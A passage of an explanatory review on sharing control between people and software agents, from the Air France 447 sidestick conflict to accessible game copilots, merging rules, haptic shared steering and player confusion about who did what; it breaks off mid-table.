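| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, probably because ice crystals have blocked the airspeed probes. The pilot in the right seat takes the controls. |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins. The right-seat pilot keeps raising the nose. |
| 2:11:37 | The left-seat pilot says "controls to the left" and takes priority. The right-seat pilot takes it back almost immediately without saying so. |
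| About 2:13:47 | Both pilots move their sidesticks. The right-seat pilot tells the other to take the controls. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. |

The aircraft had already stalled when the pilots struggled over priority at 2:11:37, and their simultaneous inputs came about 40 seconds before the end of the flight. While he briefly had priority, the left-seat pilot pushed his stick fully left twice. Recovery required lowering the nose, so he would not necessarily have saved the aircraft by keeping priority.

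In BEA's summary, the accident began with the inconsistent airspeeds and continued with inappropriate control inputs. The crew did not connect the lost airspeeds with the right procedure, were late to notice and correct the deviation, and did not recognize the approaching stall or the stall itself. The summary does not list the sidestick logic as a cause. BEA could not explain why the right-seat pilot took priority back, and treats the exchange as a sign that the pilots' division of work had broken down.

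A commentator in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* calls the sidestick design a major contributor to the crash. The two sticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. With linked sticks, the left-seat pilot might have noticed earlier that his colleague was still pulling back, although we can't tell from the recordings whether he would have acted on it.

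Linked controls don't prevent such conflicts on their own. The Boeing 777's two control columns are normally linked, so each pilot can feel the other's movements. Yet Dubois reports in *Conflicting Crew Inputs Caused Air France 777 Incident, BEA Says* that opposing inputs explained a partial loss of control on a 777 at Paris in April 2022, after the crew had broken off a landing.

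## Dividing the actions so that none is shared

The simplest way to prevent opposing inputs is to let only one actor command each action. For each action i, strict separation executes

u_i = h_i if the person owns action i, otherwise a_i

The system needs no weights, thresholds or predictions of the person's goal. A pilot who controls the steering has the full range of the stick whatever the agent does, and a pilot who controls the jump button knows that the car jumps only when they press it. Ahmetovic and colleagues recommend strict separation because, they argue, when two actors control the same action, players can't easily tell who is responsible for it or what their own input did.

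Someone still has to decide who owns what, ideally according to what the player can do and wants to keep.

### Games that divide the work

Mario Kart 8 Deluxe, a racing game, has an auto-accelerate setting that takes over the accelerator completely. This is an easy action to give up, because holding down a button for most of a race takes effort but few decisions. The game's Smart Steering feature helps keep the car on the road while the player is also steering, so steering is shared.

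*Automation Confusion* (Cimolino, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a finer division in the first two Bayonetta games. In automatic mode, the player chooses the attack, while the software moves the character and chooses which enemy to hit. Zac - O Esquilo, a one-button version of the arcade game Frogger, divides even a single movement. The player decides when to move, and an algorithm decides the direction.

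Cimolino (2023) writes in *Improving the Accessibility of Digital Games Using Partial Automation* that, before the EQUIS laboratory's own studies, nobody had systematically tested whether such features make games more accessible.

### Dino Dash and Dozo Quest

One of those studies took place in a rehabilitation hospital. Cimolino, Askari and Graham (2021), in *Beyond Fun*, asked six people with spinal cord injuries, aged 23 to 33, to play games while using a pedalling machine. Three had paraplegia, which affects the legs and trunk, and three had tetraplegia, which also affects the arms. Two could pedal for themselves. For the other four, a motor turned the pedals and moved their legs.

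In Dino Dash, the player guides a dinosaur around an arena and races computer-controlled rivals to bring ten eggs back to a nest. Pedalling sets the dinosaur's speed, a stick sets its direction, and a button fires a shot that makes rivals drop their eggs. In Dozo Quest, the player rolls a spiky ball through a dungeon to find and defeat a final enemy. Pedalling again sets the speed, and the gamepad controls direction and attack.

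The researchers automated an input only if the player couldn't provide it with any of the available devices. Players who couldn't use a gamepad could try an arcade joystick or a switch they operated by biting. One woman with tetraplegia steered with the joystick and attacked with the bite switch, while software set the speed.

The six participants first played MOTOmax, a commercial game for the same machine that rewards fast, even pedalling. They then played Dino Dash and Dozo Quest, spending about ten minutes on each game. An interview of about half an hour followed. MOTOmax has no automation, and its score never rises when the motor does the pedalling. One man who couldn't pedal spent his time on MOTOmax waiting for the next game. All six said the two partially automated games would have improved their rehabilitation.

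EQUIS's summary of a companion paper reports that all six players could play both games and liked the personalized controls, but the software's behaviour confused some of them. *Automation Confusion* reports that some players disliked the automated actions and tried to control those actions themselves.

The study shows that dividing the actions can make a game playable for people with very different abilities. It doesn't show that division works better than blending or priority, because it tested neither. The comparison with MOTOmax is also weak, since MOTOmax is a different game and everyone played it first.

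People may also want to give up actions they are able to perform. One man who could both pedal and use the gamepad said he might have preferred to play Dino Dash without the gamepad, so that he could concentrate on exercising. He eventually decided that using his hands too was better. The version he first wanted would have required Cimolino and colleagues to automate actions he could perform himself.

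### What players keep and what they give away

Ahmetovic and colleagues studied how disabled players already divide the controls with human partners. They spoke with 14 people in four individual interviews and four focus groups, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The participants included disabled players, people who assist them and six accessibility experts, and some had more than one role. Most of the disabled participants had motor impairments, and one was blind. The researchers also described a hypothetical system in which players would choose which actions to control and software would perform the rest.

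Most participants kept their controls strictly separate and usually agreed on the division before playing. They gave several reasons for who got what:

- **Ability.** A man who has difficulty with his left hand moves the actions he uses most to the right side of the controller and leaves the rest to a friend.
- **Importance.** A woman keeps most of the commands to stay in control of the game, and gives her copilot the camera, which she can't manage at the same time as everything else.
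- **Function.** One pair gives all the movement controls to one player and everything else to the other.

These reasons can conflict, because the action that matters most to a player may also be the hardest to perform. Ahmetovic and colleagues suggest first working out which inputs the player can manage, and how many, then using them for the actions that give the player the greatest sense of control.

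The interviews contain less evidence about what happens when controls overlap. One expert had seen overlap mostly in families and among children, where it became unclear who was doing what. Another said this uncertainty could cause confusion and frustration. These are impressions of other people's play, but the players' own habits are consistent with them. The choices in the GamePals study are too, since ten of 13 players shared no action with the copilot.

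No participant suggested giving software control of the overall strategy, and several said the player should stay in charge. They differed on smaller decisions. Six imagined a copilot that only followed instructions, while two would let it act alone within a fixed set of actions. Two others expected it to act on its own under precise rules, such as not wasting ammunition. None of the 14 had used a software copilot, so they were predicting what they would want.

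Dividing the buttons can also hand over more decisions than it seems to. The copilot who controls the camera described pointing it at an enemy for the player to attack, which means the copilot largely chose the target even though the player pressed the attack button.

### Able to use each control, but not all at once

Partial automation originally covered only inputs that a player can't provide, but Ahmetovic and colleagues found that the main problem was often having to use several controls at once or in quick succession, such as moving while turning the camera. With suitable equipment, most of their participants could operate each control on its own. The researchers call this problem the "curse of dimensionality", a term from machine learning.

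A standard gamepad is designed for two hands, with each thumb covering a stick and four buttons. Suppose a player can use only one finger and takes half a second to move it from one control to the next. With four controls, the player can return to each only once every two seconds. Giving two controls to a copilot cuts the wait to one second, and giving away three lets the player keep a finger on the last one all the time.

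This strengthens the case for dividing the actions, because giving up any one of them leaves more time for the others. Players who can operate every control individually can also keep the ones they enjoy most. But the division may not need to be permanent, because a player who steers well when nothing else is happening doesn't need a copilot to steer for the whole match.

### Separate commands with shared consequences

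Separate commands still affect the same car. Suppose the pilot steers round a bend with a radius of 20 metres while the agent controls the speed. The sideways acceleration is v²/r, where v is the speed and r is the radius. At 10 metres per second it is 5 m/s², which ordinary tyres can handle on a dry road. If the agent speeds up to 14 metres per second, the acceleration rises to 9.8 m/s², and the car will probably slide wide of the path the pilot chose, even though the system has executed the pilot's steering exactly.

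Mascetti and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a GamePals player controlled the boost while the software copilot steered. The car was heading for the ball when the player boosted. As the fuel ran down, the copilot turned away towards a charging pad, and the player couldn't understand why. Under equal averaging, the player could have pushed the stick back towards the ball, but here the player could influence the steering only by using less fuel, and had no reason to suspect that this would help.

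One actor can also counteract an action that belongs to the other. In another session, the software braked while the pilot was accelerating. The pilot liked this because it kept the speed under control, but a pilot who wanted to go faster could not have released the brake.

The division is even less clear when choosing one action rules out the others. In Ninja Showdown, a research game from *Automation Confusion*, two fighters each choose a sword, a bomb or a dart. Swords beat bombs, bombs beat darts, and darts beat swords. The player has one button, which selects the sword. If the player doesn't press it, the software chooses a bomb or a dart.

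| Opponent's weapon | Player presses the button | Player doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Win | Draw or loss |
| Dart | Loss | Win or draw |
| Sword | Draw | Win or loss |

Either the player or the software controls each weapon, never both, but the player's button also determines whether the software chooses at all, so the player effectively has priority. Against a dart or a sword, the player can win only by leaving the choice to the software. To help the player, the game shows which weapon the software is set to use.

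### Actions a player can only partly perform

Under a fixed division, a player who makes mistakes with an action must either keep sole control of it or give it up. Three GamePals players had difficulty steering accurately. One had chosen to share the steering with her human copilot, who could steer the other way when she turned too far. The other two steered alone, so their copilots could compensate only through other actions, such as braking.

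Averaging the two inputs is a middle option. If both actors want to go the same way, the result is usually more accurate than the pilot's steering alone, and the pilot's input still counts for half.

Sometimes a designer can divide the action itself. One expert in the interviews described a father with weakness on one side of his body who wanted to play the shooting game Call of Duty with his son. The son looked around and aimed, and the father fired. This works because aiming and firing are separate inputs. Steering is much harder to divide, because the player may struggle with how far to turn, which is a single number.

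### Splits that change during play

Players may also need more help at some moments than at others. One woman in the interviews hoped she wouldn't need the same level of help for an entire game, and imagined software that took over more in certain scenes. The blind participant already hands full control to a human copilot for sections he can't manage alone.

Needs and preferences can change over longer periods too. One GamePals player could play without help but thought his degenerative condition might eventually stop him. He had given the boost to the copilot and was relieved not to have to think about fuel. After playing, he realized that boosting mattered more than he had expected, and said he would control it himself if he continued.

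If the split changes over time, each action still has only one owner at any moment, so the system never has to merge two commands. But someone has to decide when ownership changes, and if that is the player, they need a way to request the change. A GamePals player suggested using spare buttons to switch between support strategies prepared in advance. The same buttons could switch between divisions of the controls, but like a takeover button, they would give the player one more thing to operate.

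The software could instead detect that the player is struggling and take over an action, or give actions back as the player improves. Two experts suggested reducing the help this way. But a player may then press a button that worked a moment ago and get no response, which undermines the clarity that makes strict separation attractive. Suddenly changing who controls the steering can also make it jump, as happens under priority arbitration.

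As a compromise, the software can propose a new division and let the player accept or reject it. One expert wanted the software to base these proposals on an assessment of the player's abilities, while a player warned that they shouldn't disrupt the game. Making the proposals between matches would satisfy both, but it wouldn't help a player who gets into difficulty during a match.

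## Whose intent prevails when the two disagree

When the person and the agent both control the same action, the merging rule sets how much each one's command counts. But the one whose command counts for more doesn't always reach its goal.

### Authority and outcome

An actor's authority is the change in the executed command for each unit of change in that actor's own command, while the other's stays the same. If h is the pilot's command, a is the agent's and u is what the car executes, then

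pilot's authority = Δu/Δh, agent's authority = Δu/Δa

If moving the stick by 0.1 changes the steering by 0.05, the pilot's authority is 0.5. The table shows five rules applied to three steering moments. Negative values are to the left. The equal average counts a zero as a command.

| Rule | Authority (pilot, agent) | Pilot -1, agent 0 | Pilot -0.6, agent 0.6 | Pilot 0.1, agent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
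| Capped sum | 1, 1 (below the cap) | -1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Equal average | 0.5, 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Blend, agent weight 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 | -0.3 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Human priority, dead zone 0.2 | 1, 0 outside the dead zone; 0, 1 inside it | -1 | -0.6 | 0.8 |
| Agent priority whenever commands differ | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

When the pilot steers fully left and the agent steers straight, the car makes the full turn under the capped sum and human priority, half the turn under the average, and no turn under agent priority. When they steer equally hard in opposite directions, the sum and the average both send the car straight, so neither the pilot nor the agent prevails. The blend turns the car in the agent's direction, but at only 40% of the agent's steering angle.

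In the last column, both want to go right, but the pilot wants only a slight turn. Human priority gives the agent full control because the pilot's command of 0.1 falls inside the dead zone. The capped sum turns the car more sharply than either wanted. Although the sum treats both actors alike in all three columns, the pilot prevails in one of the other two and neither prevails in the other.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

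A car's path depends on steering over time, so the actor who steers for longer can outweigh the one who steers harder. Suppose the pilot steers fully left for 0.2 seconds and then lets go, while the agent steers right at 0.3 for a full second. An equal average halves each input, so the pilot contributes -0.5 × 0.2 = -0.1 and the agent 0.15 × 1 = 0.15. If the car's heading changes in proportion to the steering, the car ends up pointing right, although the pilot pushed more than three times as hard. Software can hold a stick over indefinitely, while a pilot with a muscle condition may tire quickly.

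An agent that can see the pilot's command has a further advantage. If it wants the car to steer at 0.1 and sees the pilot at -0.6, it can send 0.8 and get exactly what it wants. If the pilot then moves to -0.7, the agent moves to 0.9 and the steering stays at 0.1. With r as the change in the agent's command for each unit of change in the pilot's, the pilot's effective authority under an equal average is

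0.5 × (1 + r)

Under the same merging rule, the pilot has full authority if the agent copies every change the pilot makes (r = 1). If the agent instead cancels every change (r = -1), the pilot has no effective authority until the agent reaches the end of its range.

Whose intent prevails also depends on what the copilot is trying to do. In the GamePals study by Mascetti and colleagues, human and software copilots worked under the same merging rules, so a player who shared the steering had the same authority with each. The human copilot was a researcher who tried to help players achieve their own goals without imposing any decisions, whereas the software copilot was a bot trained to play alone and did not try to follow the player's lead.

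The agent also has the exact positions of the ball and both cars, so it may start turning before the pilot has seen a reason to. Among people, the first movement strongly predicts who will prevail. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2019), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, analysed 17 pairs who watched two brief displays and judged which one contained an odd patch. When partners disagreed, they moved a shared cursor to one side or the other. The cursor followed the average of their movements, and each could feel the other's force through a handle.

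The pair's final choice matched the side toward which a handle first moved 88.5% of the time, even though that first movement was less than a tenth of the full distance. The partner whose choice prevailed also pushed harder, with a peak force of 0.75 newtons against the other's 0.43. This doesn't prove that moving early or pushing hard determines the choice, because confident people may do both and their partners may be yielding to their confidence. Pairs took 2.9 seconds on average to decide, compared with 0.9 seconds for a person alone, which suggests that they were negotiating and not just following whoever moved first. A software agent that always responds quickly and at full strength could appear confident even when it has no good reason to be.

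The faster partner doesn't always set the pace, however. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026) linked the wrists of ten pairs of people with a virtual elastic band and let them reach for targets at their own speed. The slower partner's natural pace predicted how fast the pair moved. The slower partners adapted too, and without added resistance both partners moved faster together than they had alone. These pairs agreed on the target and differed only in pace, so the result may not apply when a pilot and an agent are heading for different places.

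The partner who applies more force also does not always have more influence. In *Interacting humans use forces in specific frequencies to exchange information by touch* (2022), one partner pushed harder and did more of the physical work, but the other had more influence on how their partner's force changed from moment to moment, at frequencies of roughly 2 to 7 hertz. *Haptic Connection to a Partner Enhances Motor Learning Retention in Older Adults* reports that the more skilled of two linked partners led.

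### Negotiating through the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel, so the driver can change the balance of authority by gripping harder or relaxing. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) compare this to two people moving a piece of furniture. Each feels what the other is trying to do and can resist or give way.

A simple model treats the driver and the motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards the angle it wants. If θ_h and θ_a are those angles and k_h and k_a are the stiffnesses of the springs, the wheel settles at

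θ = (k_h θ_h + k_a θ_a)/(k_h + k_a)

The wheel's angle is a weighted blend of the driver's target and the motor's. The driver's share of authority is k_h/(k_h + k_a), where k_h is the driver's stiffness and k_a is the motor's. If the driver steers toward 30 degrees left, the motor steers toward 30 degrees right and both are equally stiff, the wheel stays straight. If the driver tenses their arms and triples their stiffness, the wheel turns 15 degrees left, and if they relax to a third of the original stiffness, it turns 15 degrees right. The driver can change their share of authority this way without pressing a button or crossing a threshold.

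The stiffness of the link between partners affects how they work together. According to *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics*, people joined by a soft link share their movement goals and both track a target better, while research on rigid links suggests that the less capable partner follows the more capable one. A person may also need to feel a partner clearly before settling into a role. In *Learning acquisition of consistent leader–follower relationships depends on implicit haptic interactions*, pairs carried a simulated beam without being told that they were working together. They developed clear leader and follower roles only when the haptic feedback was strong.

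A motor can push harder the longer the wheel stays away from the angle the automation is aiming for. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, one part of the motor's push was proportional to the gap between the actual and desired wheel angles, and another part built up for as long as the gap lasted. At their settings for haptic shared control, the push against a constant gap would double after half a second and triple after a second. But the automation also replanned its route about every 0.3 seconds from the car's current position and steering angle, which moved its target towards what the driver was already doing. Even so, Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that their settings gave the automation more control than the driver.

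### Hidden obstacles in a driving simulator

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this system at the University of Michigan with 11 drivers aged 23 to 40. The simulated vehicle travelled at a constant 10 metres per second along an 850-metre track with ten obstacles on the centreline. Drivers had to stay close to the centreline and steer round the obstacles, which appeared about four seconds ahead.

On each run, the researchers hid two random obstacles from the driver by not drawing them on the screen, and hid two others from the automation by not sending it their coordinates. At least one of the two could therefore detect every obstacle. The drivers knew this, but not which obstacles were affected. Each driver did three runs under each of three schemes, and three more without automation:

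- Under driver takeover, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. Pressing it again handed control back.
- Under automation takeover, the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision. It then took control to avoid the obstacle and switched off.
- Under haptic shared control, both acted on the wheel throughout.

When they steered alone, the drivers and the automation each avoided every obstacle they could detect and hit every one they couldn't. The table shows how often the vehicle hit obstacles when they shared control.

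| Scheme | Only the automation could detect it | Only the driver could detect it | Both could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takeover | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 5 of 198 (2.5%) |
| Automation takeover | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 3 of 198 (1.5%) |
| Haptic shared control | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 1 of 198 (0.5%) |

Haptic shared control and driver takeover made up for the driver's errors best. Automation takeover did significantly worse because drivers often refused to let go of the wheel, even though they knew they couldn't see some obstacles. This scheme gave the automation priority, and the researchers had made the motor stiffer so that it could overpower the driver, but the driver's grip could still prevail. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, the software could ignore the driver's grip.

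When the automation missed an obstacle, automation takeover had the best result, with no hits, although the differences between schemes were not significant in these cases. Under that scheme, the driver was already steering. Under driver takeover, the driver had to notice that the automation had missed the obstacle and then press the button. On average, the vehicle left the centreline 8.3 metres before these obstacles under driver takeover, compared with 11.0 metres under automation takeover, which is about a quarter of a second later at 10 metres per second.

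Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how far the vehicle strayed from the centreline while avoiding an obstacle. Haptic shared control had the smallest average deviation, at 2.48 metres, significantly less than the 2.63 for driver takeover and 2.74 for automation takeover. It also had the fewest hits overall, with 6 out of 330, but the overall difference between the schemes was not significant. The best case for haptic shared control is that it did not do significantly worse than another scheme on any of the three measures, whether the driver or the automation had missed the obstacle.

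Sharing control also caused some errors. Across the three schemes, the vehicle hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both the driver and the automation could detect, although neither had hit any of these when steering alone.

Failures were much more common in the experiment than they would be on a road. One obstacle in five was invisible to the driver and another fifth were invisible to the automation, so the drivers had reason to stay alert. Someone who has driven for months without a failure would probably react more slowly, which would hurt driver takeover most.

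### When the agent is wrong

George and colleagues tested what happens when driving automation fails without warning. On every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist, as though it hadn't detected them, and the driver had to intervene. The researchers compared haptic shared control with a mode that gave the driver priority.

Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner under haptic shared control than under driver priority, and their minimum time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer. The difference in reaction time is hard to interpret because under haptic shared control it was measured to when the driver began to push against the automation, and under driver priority to when the driver gained authority. Time to collision is a fairer comparison, and it also favours haptic shared control.

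In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several merging rules with an agent that was usually wrong. The agent was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulation, 14 people used a gamepad to help it put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. Under every rule, the agent moved the robot alone whenever the person gave no input.

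When the person did give input, one rule averaged the two commands equally and another executed only the person's command. The last gave the agent a weight of

w = 1/(1 + e^(-6c))

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. If the commands point the same way, c is 1 and the agent's weight is above 99%. At right angles, the weight is 50%. If they point in opposite directions, it falls below 1%, so the person prevails.

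| Who controlled the robot | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal average | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Human priority | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Weight based on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

All three rules were significantly better than the person alone on the real robot, but only the agreement rule was in the simulation. The equal average gave no improvement there, probably because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the agent's. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the rules against each other, and the ranking of human priority and the agreement rule reversed between the two settings, so it isn't clear which of the two is better.

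The agreement rule would be cruder on a single steering axis, where two commands can only point the same way or opposite ways. If the pilot steers at 0.1 and the agent at 0.8, they count as agreeing, so the car steers at almost 0.8. A pilot who wants a gentler turn would have to steer the other way. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their blends can cause a collision when the person and the agent choose different ways around an obstacle.

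The real robot's gripper had a separate rule. Once the person opened or closed it, the agent couldn't reverse this for five seconds. A similar lock in Rocket League could stop the agent from boosting for a few seconds after the pilot releases the boost button. Disjunctive triggering gives the pilot no veto, and this lock would add one without requiring another button.

Other users have been less positive about this system. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) compared it with a newer method. Users complained that the older system "often resisted their inputs", and eight of 12 ranked it last.

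A faulty agent is more dangerous when it has priority, because the person can't simply overrule it. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) identifies a related problem in systems that set the automation's level of authority based on the path the vehicle takes with the automation's help. Unsafe help can change that path and move the safety limits along with it. For example, if a system measures safety relative to the car's recent path, a slow drift towards the edge of the road may never trigger a correction. Measuring the distance to the edge would avoid this.

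### Shared goals and conflicting goals

In *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy*, Provan and Sohége (2018) argue that an accurate agent should have most of the control. They simulated a car changing lanes twice and compared four ways of combining a human's steering with an agent's. One alternated between the two every second. Another switched between them according to an oracle, a program that knew the correct path and the obstacles. The other two blended both inputs, with the human dominant in one and the agent dominant in the other. In both blends, the non-dominant actor's weight rose as the car strayed from the path.

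The "human" was also a control program. When it gave no input, as if the driver had fallen asleep, the human-dominated blend and the oracle did very badly because they let the car stray before the agent intervened. When it steered towards an obstacle, all four methods avoided a crash, and the agent-dominated blend was the smoothest. That blend also performed best under most delays and, by a small margin, during a one-second burst of noise. Delaying the final merged command was catastrophic for every method.

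These results follow largely from the set-up. Provan and Sohége meant to compare identical and conflicting objectives, but both programs followed the same path and differed only in how they balanced position against heading. They scored every method by its distance from that path. If a driver had wanted to take a different road, leaving the path would have counted as an error, and giving the agent control would have looked like the solution. The study supports giving an accurate agent control when the person has the same goal but steers badly or not at all, but it doesn't show who should have control when the two disagree about where to go.

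### Who should prevail

When the person and the agent disagree about the goal, the person should usually prevail. Skill at reaching the ball doesn't give the agent a better claim to decide whether to go for the ball or the boost pad. None of these experiments tested this directly, because the people and agents were supposed to be doing the same task.

When the person and the agent share a goal, the more accurate one should have more control, especially if the gap in ability is large. In Pezzulo and colleagues' experiment, pairs with similar visual sensitivity made better decisions than their better member alone. When one member's sensitivity was less than 0.4 times the other's, the pair did worse than the better member alone. A strong agent may need only occasional correction. In another of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the agent completed 91% of subtasks alone. Under the agreement rule,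 it completed 95% with help from an expert who gave input on only 14% of the steps.

When the driver and the automation disagree about a hazard, the one that detected it should prevail, but a designer can't know in advance which one that will be, so the choice of scheme depends on which misses more hazards. Suppose the driver misses nothing and the Michigan hit rates hold. Automation takeover would then lead to fewer hits than haptic shared control only if the automation missed more than a quarter of the obstacles. This estimate is rough because it rests on six hits, but it suggests that leaving the automation out of the steering until an emergency makes sense only if the driver is very reliable and the automation is quite poor.

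The commands alone often don't show why the pilot and the agent disagree. If the pilot steers left and the agent steers right, the pilot may have a different goal or may not have seen an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues' agreement rule favours the person in both cases, which is right for the boost pad but wrong for the hidden obstacle. Giving the agent priority only to prevent collisions, as in Baumgärtner and colleagues' small robot, could avoid this problem. A force on the wheel can also help by warning the driver that the automation may have detected something, while still letting them push back.

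## Coordination and confusion during play

A pilot and copilot can interfere with each other even when they want the same thing. If the car jumps just as the pilot lines up a shot, the pilot has to work out who pressed the button, and why, while the match goes on. The GamePals study looked closely at such moments, and each of its players tried both a human and a software copilot.

### One match with each copilot

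Mascetti and colleagues recruited 13 people whose upper-limb impairments made a standard controller difficult to use. Seven had muscular dystrophy. All 13 played video games at least once a week, five had played Rocket League before, and three had shared control with another person.

For each of six actions (steering, accelerating, braking, jumping, boosting and using the handbrake), the players chose whether to control it, give it to the copilot or share it. They then played two matches of about five minutes against a computer opponent, with the same division of control in both. In one match the copilot was a researcher, and in the other it was the bot Nexto. The order of the matches varied between players.

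After each match, the players rated their workload from 0 to 100 (lower is better) and their experience from 1 to 7 (higher is better). The table gives the averages, along with goals scored minus goals conceded.

| | Human copilot | Software copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal difference | -0.38 | 0.08 |
| Workload: total | 45.06 | 48.28 |
| Mental demand | 45.00 | 53.46 |
| Physical demand | 45.77 | 44.62 |
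| Time pressure | 51.15 | 46.15 |
| Effort | 53.85 | 48.08 |
| Performance | 56.79 | 56.43 |
| Frustration | 36.15 | 34.23 |
| Experience: competence | 4.05 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy | 4.56 | 4.69 |
| Immersion | 3.92 | 4.15 |
| Intuitive controls | 6.46 | 6.44 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Goal differences varied widely between players, with a standard deviation of about three goals, so a gap of 0.46 between the copilots means little. Total workload was slightly higher with the software, but a plain average of the six ratings was slightly lower (47.2 against 48.1), so even the direction of the difference is unclear.

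One copilot may still have been better than the other, because the study had too few players to detect a difference reliably. The researchers calculated that they needed 17 players for an 80% chance of detecting a large difference. With 13, the chance was about 68%, and it would have been lower for smaller differences.

The study also had no match without a copilot, so the evidence that shared control helped comes from the players' own reports. Seven said they could not have played without support, and ten said they would keep using the software copilot at home.

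### Why players chose one or the other

Seven players preferred the human copilot, five preferred the software and one stated no preference. Those who chose the human mostly said that playing with a person felt more natural and that they could talk to him. Those who chose the software liked not having to ask anyone for help, and two of them thought it played better. Three also felt it supported them more, although they had assigned the same actions to both copilots.

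Players disagreed most about whether the software was predictable. One experienced player said, "I knew what I had to do and what it had to do." A player new to Rocket League could not see any logic in its jumps. Three of the five people who had played the game before preferred the software, compared with two of the eight who had not. These numbers are small, but they fit the researchers' impression that people who knew similar games adapted to the software quickly.

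The two copilots also differed in skill, aims and what they knew about the state of the game, and only the human could talk, so a preference for one copilot could come from any of these differences. The same researcher played in all 13 human matches, so he may have become a better copilot as the study went on.

### The three players who shared an action

The study reveals little about merging rules, because only three players shared an action with the copilot and Mascetti and colleagues didn't compare the rules with any others. One player shared the steering and two shared the jump. The researchers did keep the rule the same while changing the partner, which shows how much the partner matters. The table gives the jumps for one of the two players who shared the jump.

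| | With the human copilot | With the software copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's jumps | 22 | 4 |
| Copilot's jumps | 13 | 72 |
| Pilot's share | 63% | 5% |

The pilot went from making most of the jumps to making almost none, although the merging rule gave him the same rights in both matches. He may have left the jumping to the software because he thought it played better overall, even though he disliked how it used the jump. He may also have had fewer chances, since the software jumped about once every four seconds and the car was often already in the air. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

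The other player who shared control of the jump with the software credited himself with a good jump that the software had made. This mistake is easy to make under disjunctive triggering, where a press from either the player or the software triggers the jump, because nothing on the screen shows whose press did it.

The player who shared the steering preferred the human copilot, partly because she felt he corrected her better when she turned too far. This may be because a bot trained to drive alone doesn't compensate for another driver's input. Suppose the car should steer at 0.2 and she steers at 0.8. If the two inputs are averaged equally, a copilot who notices her error has to steer at -0.4 to bring the car back to 0.2. A bot that has learned to drive alone would tend to send 0.2, the right value for a car it fully controls, so the car would steer at 0.5. The bot would correct further only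 once the car had gone off course. The researchers didn't measure her steering errors, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Working together and correcting each other

Mascetti and colleagues saw players coordinate in two ways, often switching quickly between them. In one, synergy, the pilot and copilot both contribute to the same move. In one match, the software braked while the pilot was steering towards the ball, which kept the car from overshooting and left it in position to score. In another, the human copilot used the handbrake to tighten a turn that the pilot had started.

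In correction, one actor makes up for the other's mistake, for example by boosting when the pilot has forgotten to accelerate. This gets the car moving but burns fuel that accelerating would have saved.

The paper names three players as examples of correction by the software, which boosted for them when they weren't accelerating. But according to the paper's table of who controlled what, two of them had kept the boost for themselves, so either the examples or the table must be wrong.

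Understanding each other's intentions did not always prevent mistakes. Once, the human copilot knew what the pilot was trying to do but jumped too late, and they missed a goal.

The software was less likely to be late. Mascetti and colleagues write that it could react 15 times a second, but they also write that it made a decision every 15 frames at 120 frames a second, which is eight decisions a second. The lower rate is probably right, because it comes from their detailed description of the software. An event falls halfway between two decisions on average, so the software would typically begin to respond after about 63 milliseconds, plus computing time, much sooner than a person could.

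### Losing track of who did what

Players sometimes lost track of what was happening in the car. Cimolino and colleagues had called this "automation confusion" when they studied games with a software partner. Mascetti and colleagues also saw it with the human copilot and renamed it "collaboration confusion". They trace it to false causation and unexpected actions.

False causation means crediting an action to the wrong actor. One player couldn't understand why his car kept jumping, because he had forgotten giving control of the jump to the copilot. Another boosted correctly to reach the ball but blamed herself when the software failed to hit it.

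The paper names six players who made mistakes of this kind, and five of them shared no action with the copilot. Assigning each action to only the player or the copilot therefore doesn't prevent these mistakes, because the player still has to remember who controls what. The players had chosen how to divide the actions only minutes earlier, so some of this confusion might fade with practice.

When the copilot does something unexpected, the pilot may know that the copilot acted but can't see why. This happened mostly when the copilot was software. One player was reversing towards a ball behind the car when the software made the car jump, because a car can turn round more easily in the air. He didn't understand the manoeuvre, and the car landed facing the wrong way. Another player sometimes stopped playing for a while when the software confused her.

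### How a wrong idea takes hold

*Automation Confusion* explains how such misunderstandings develop. Cimolino and colleagues asked ten adults who had played fewer than 100 hours of video games in their lives to play two games for about 15 minutes each. In Ninja Showdown, the player controls only the sword. In a version of the cave exploration game Spelunky, the character runs, climbs and jumps automatically, and the player presses a single button to use a whip, rope or bomb, whichever the software has selected.

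Cimolino and colleagues recorded the keys the players pressed and where they looked, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards. Nine of the ten players were confused about the controls at least once. The researchers sorted the players' mistaken beliefs into five types.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-attribution | The player claims an action that the software controls | "The B key brings out the bomb" |
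| Under-attribution | The player disowns an action that they control | "I can't control either fighter" |
| Extra rule | The player believes a rule that explains nothing in the game | "My opponent does what my fighter predicts" |
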